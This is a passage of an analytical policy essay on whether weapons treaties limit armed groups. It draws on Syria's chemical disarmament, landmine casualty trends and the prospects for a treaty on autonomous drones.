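Destroying a government's weapons means that armed groups can't capture them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, six days before Islamic State proclaimed its caliphate across parts of Syria and Iraq. Syria had hidden some of its chemicals, and Islamic State might never have reached the storage sites. But the group later had to make its own mustard agent, which was of poor quality.

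In 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and attributed about 98 per cent to the government and the rest to Islamic State. A treaty's success may therefore depend more on its members' behaviour than on that of groups that could never join.

The landmine treaty has had less effect on armed groups, because a homemade mine can kill a person about as well as a factory-made one. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to around 3,400 in 2013, then rose to about 6,300 in 2024 as wars spread and armed groups laid many improvised mines. Casualties might well have been higher if governments had kept the 55 million mines, but nobody can say by how much.

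For attacks that kill around ten people, drones are more like mines than chemical weapons, because an armed group can build a few that work well enough and a treaty would do little to prevent this. An attack meant to kill thousands would need far more drones, and they would have to work reliably without pilots. A group would probably have to buy or steal them from a state's factories or stockpiles. A treaty could reduce both, even if terrorists ignored it.
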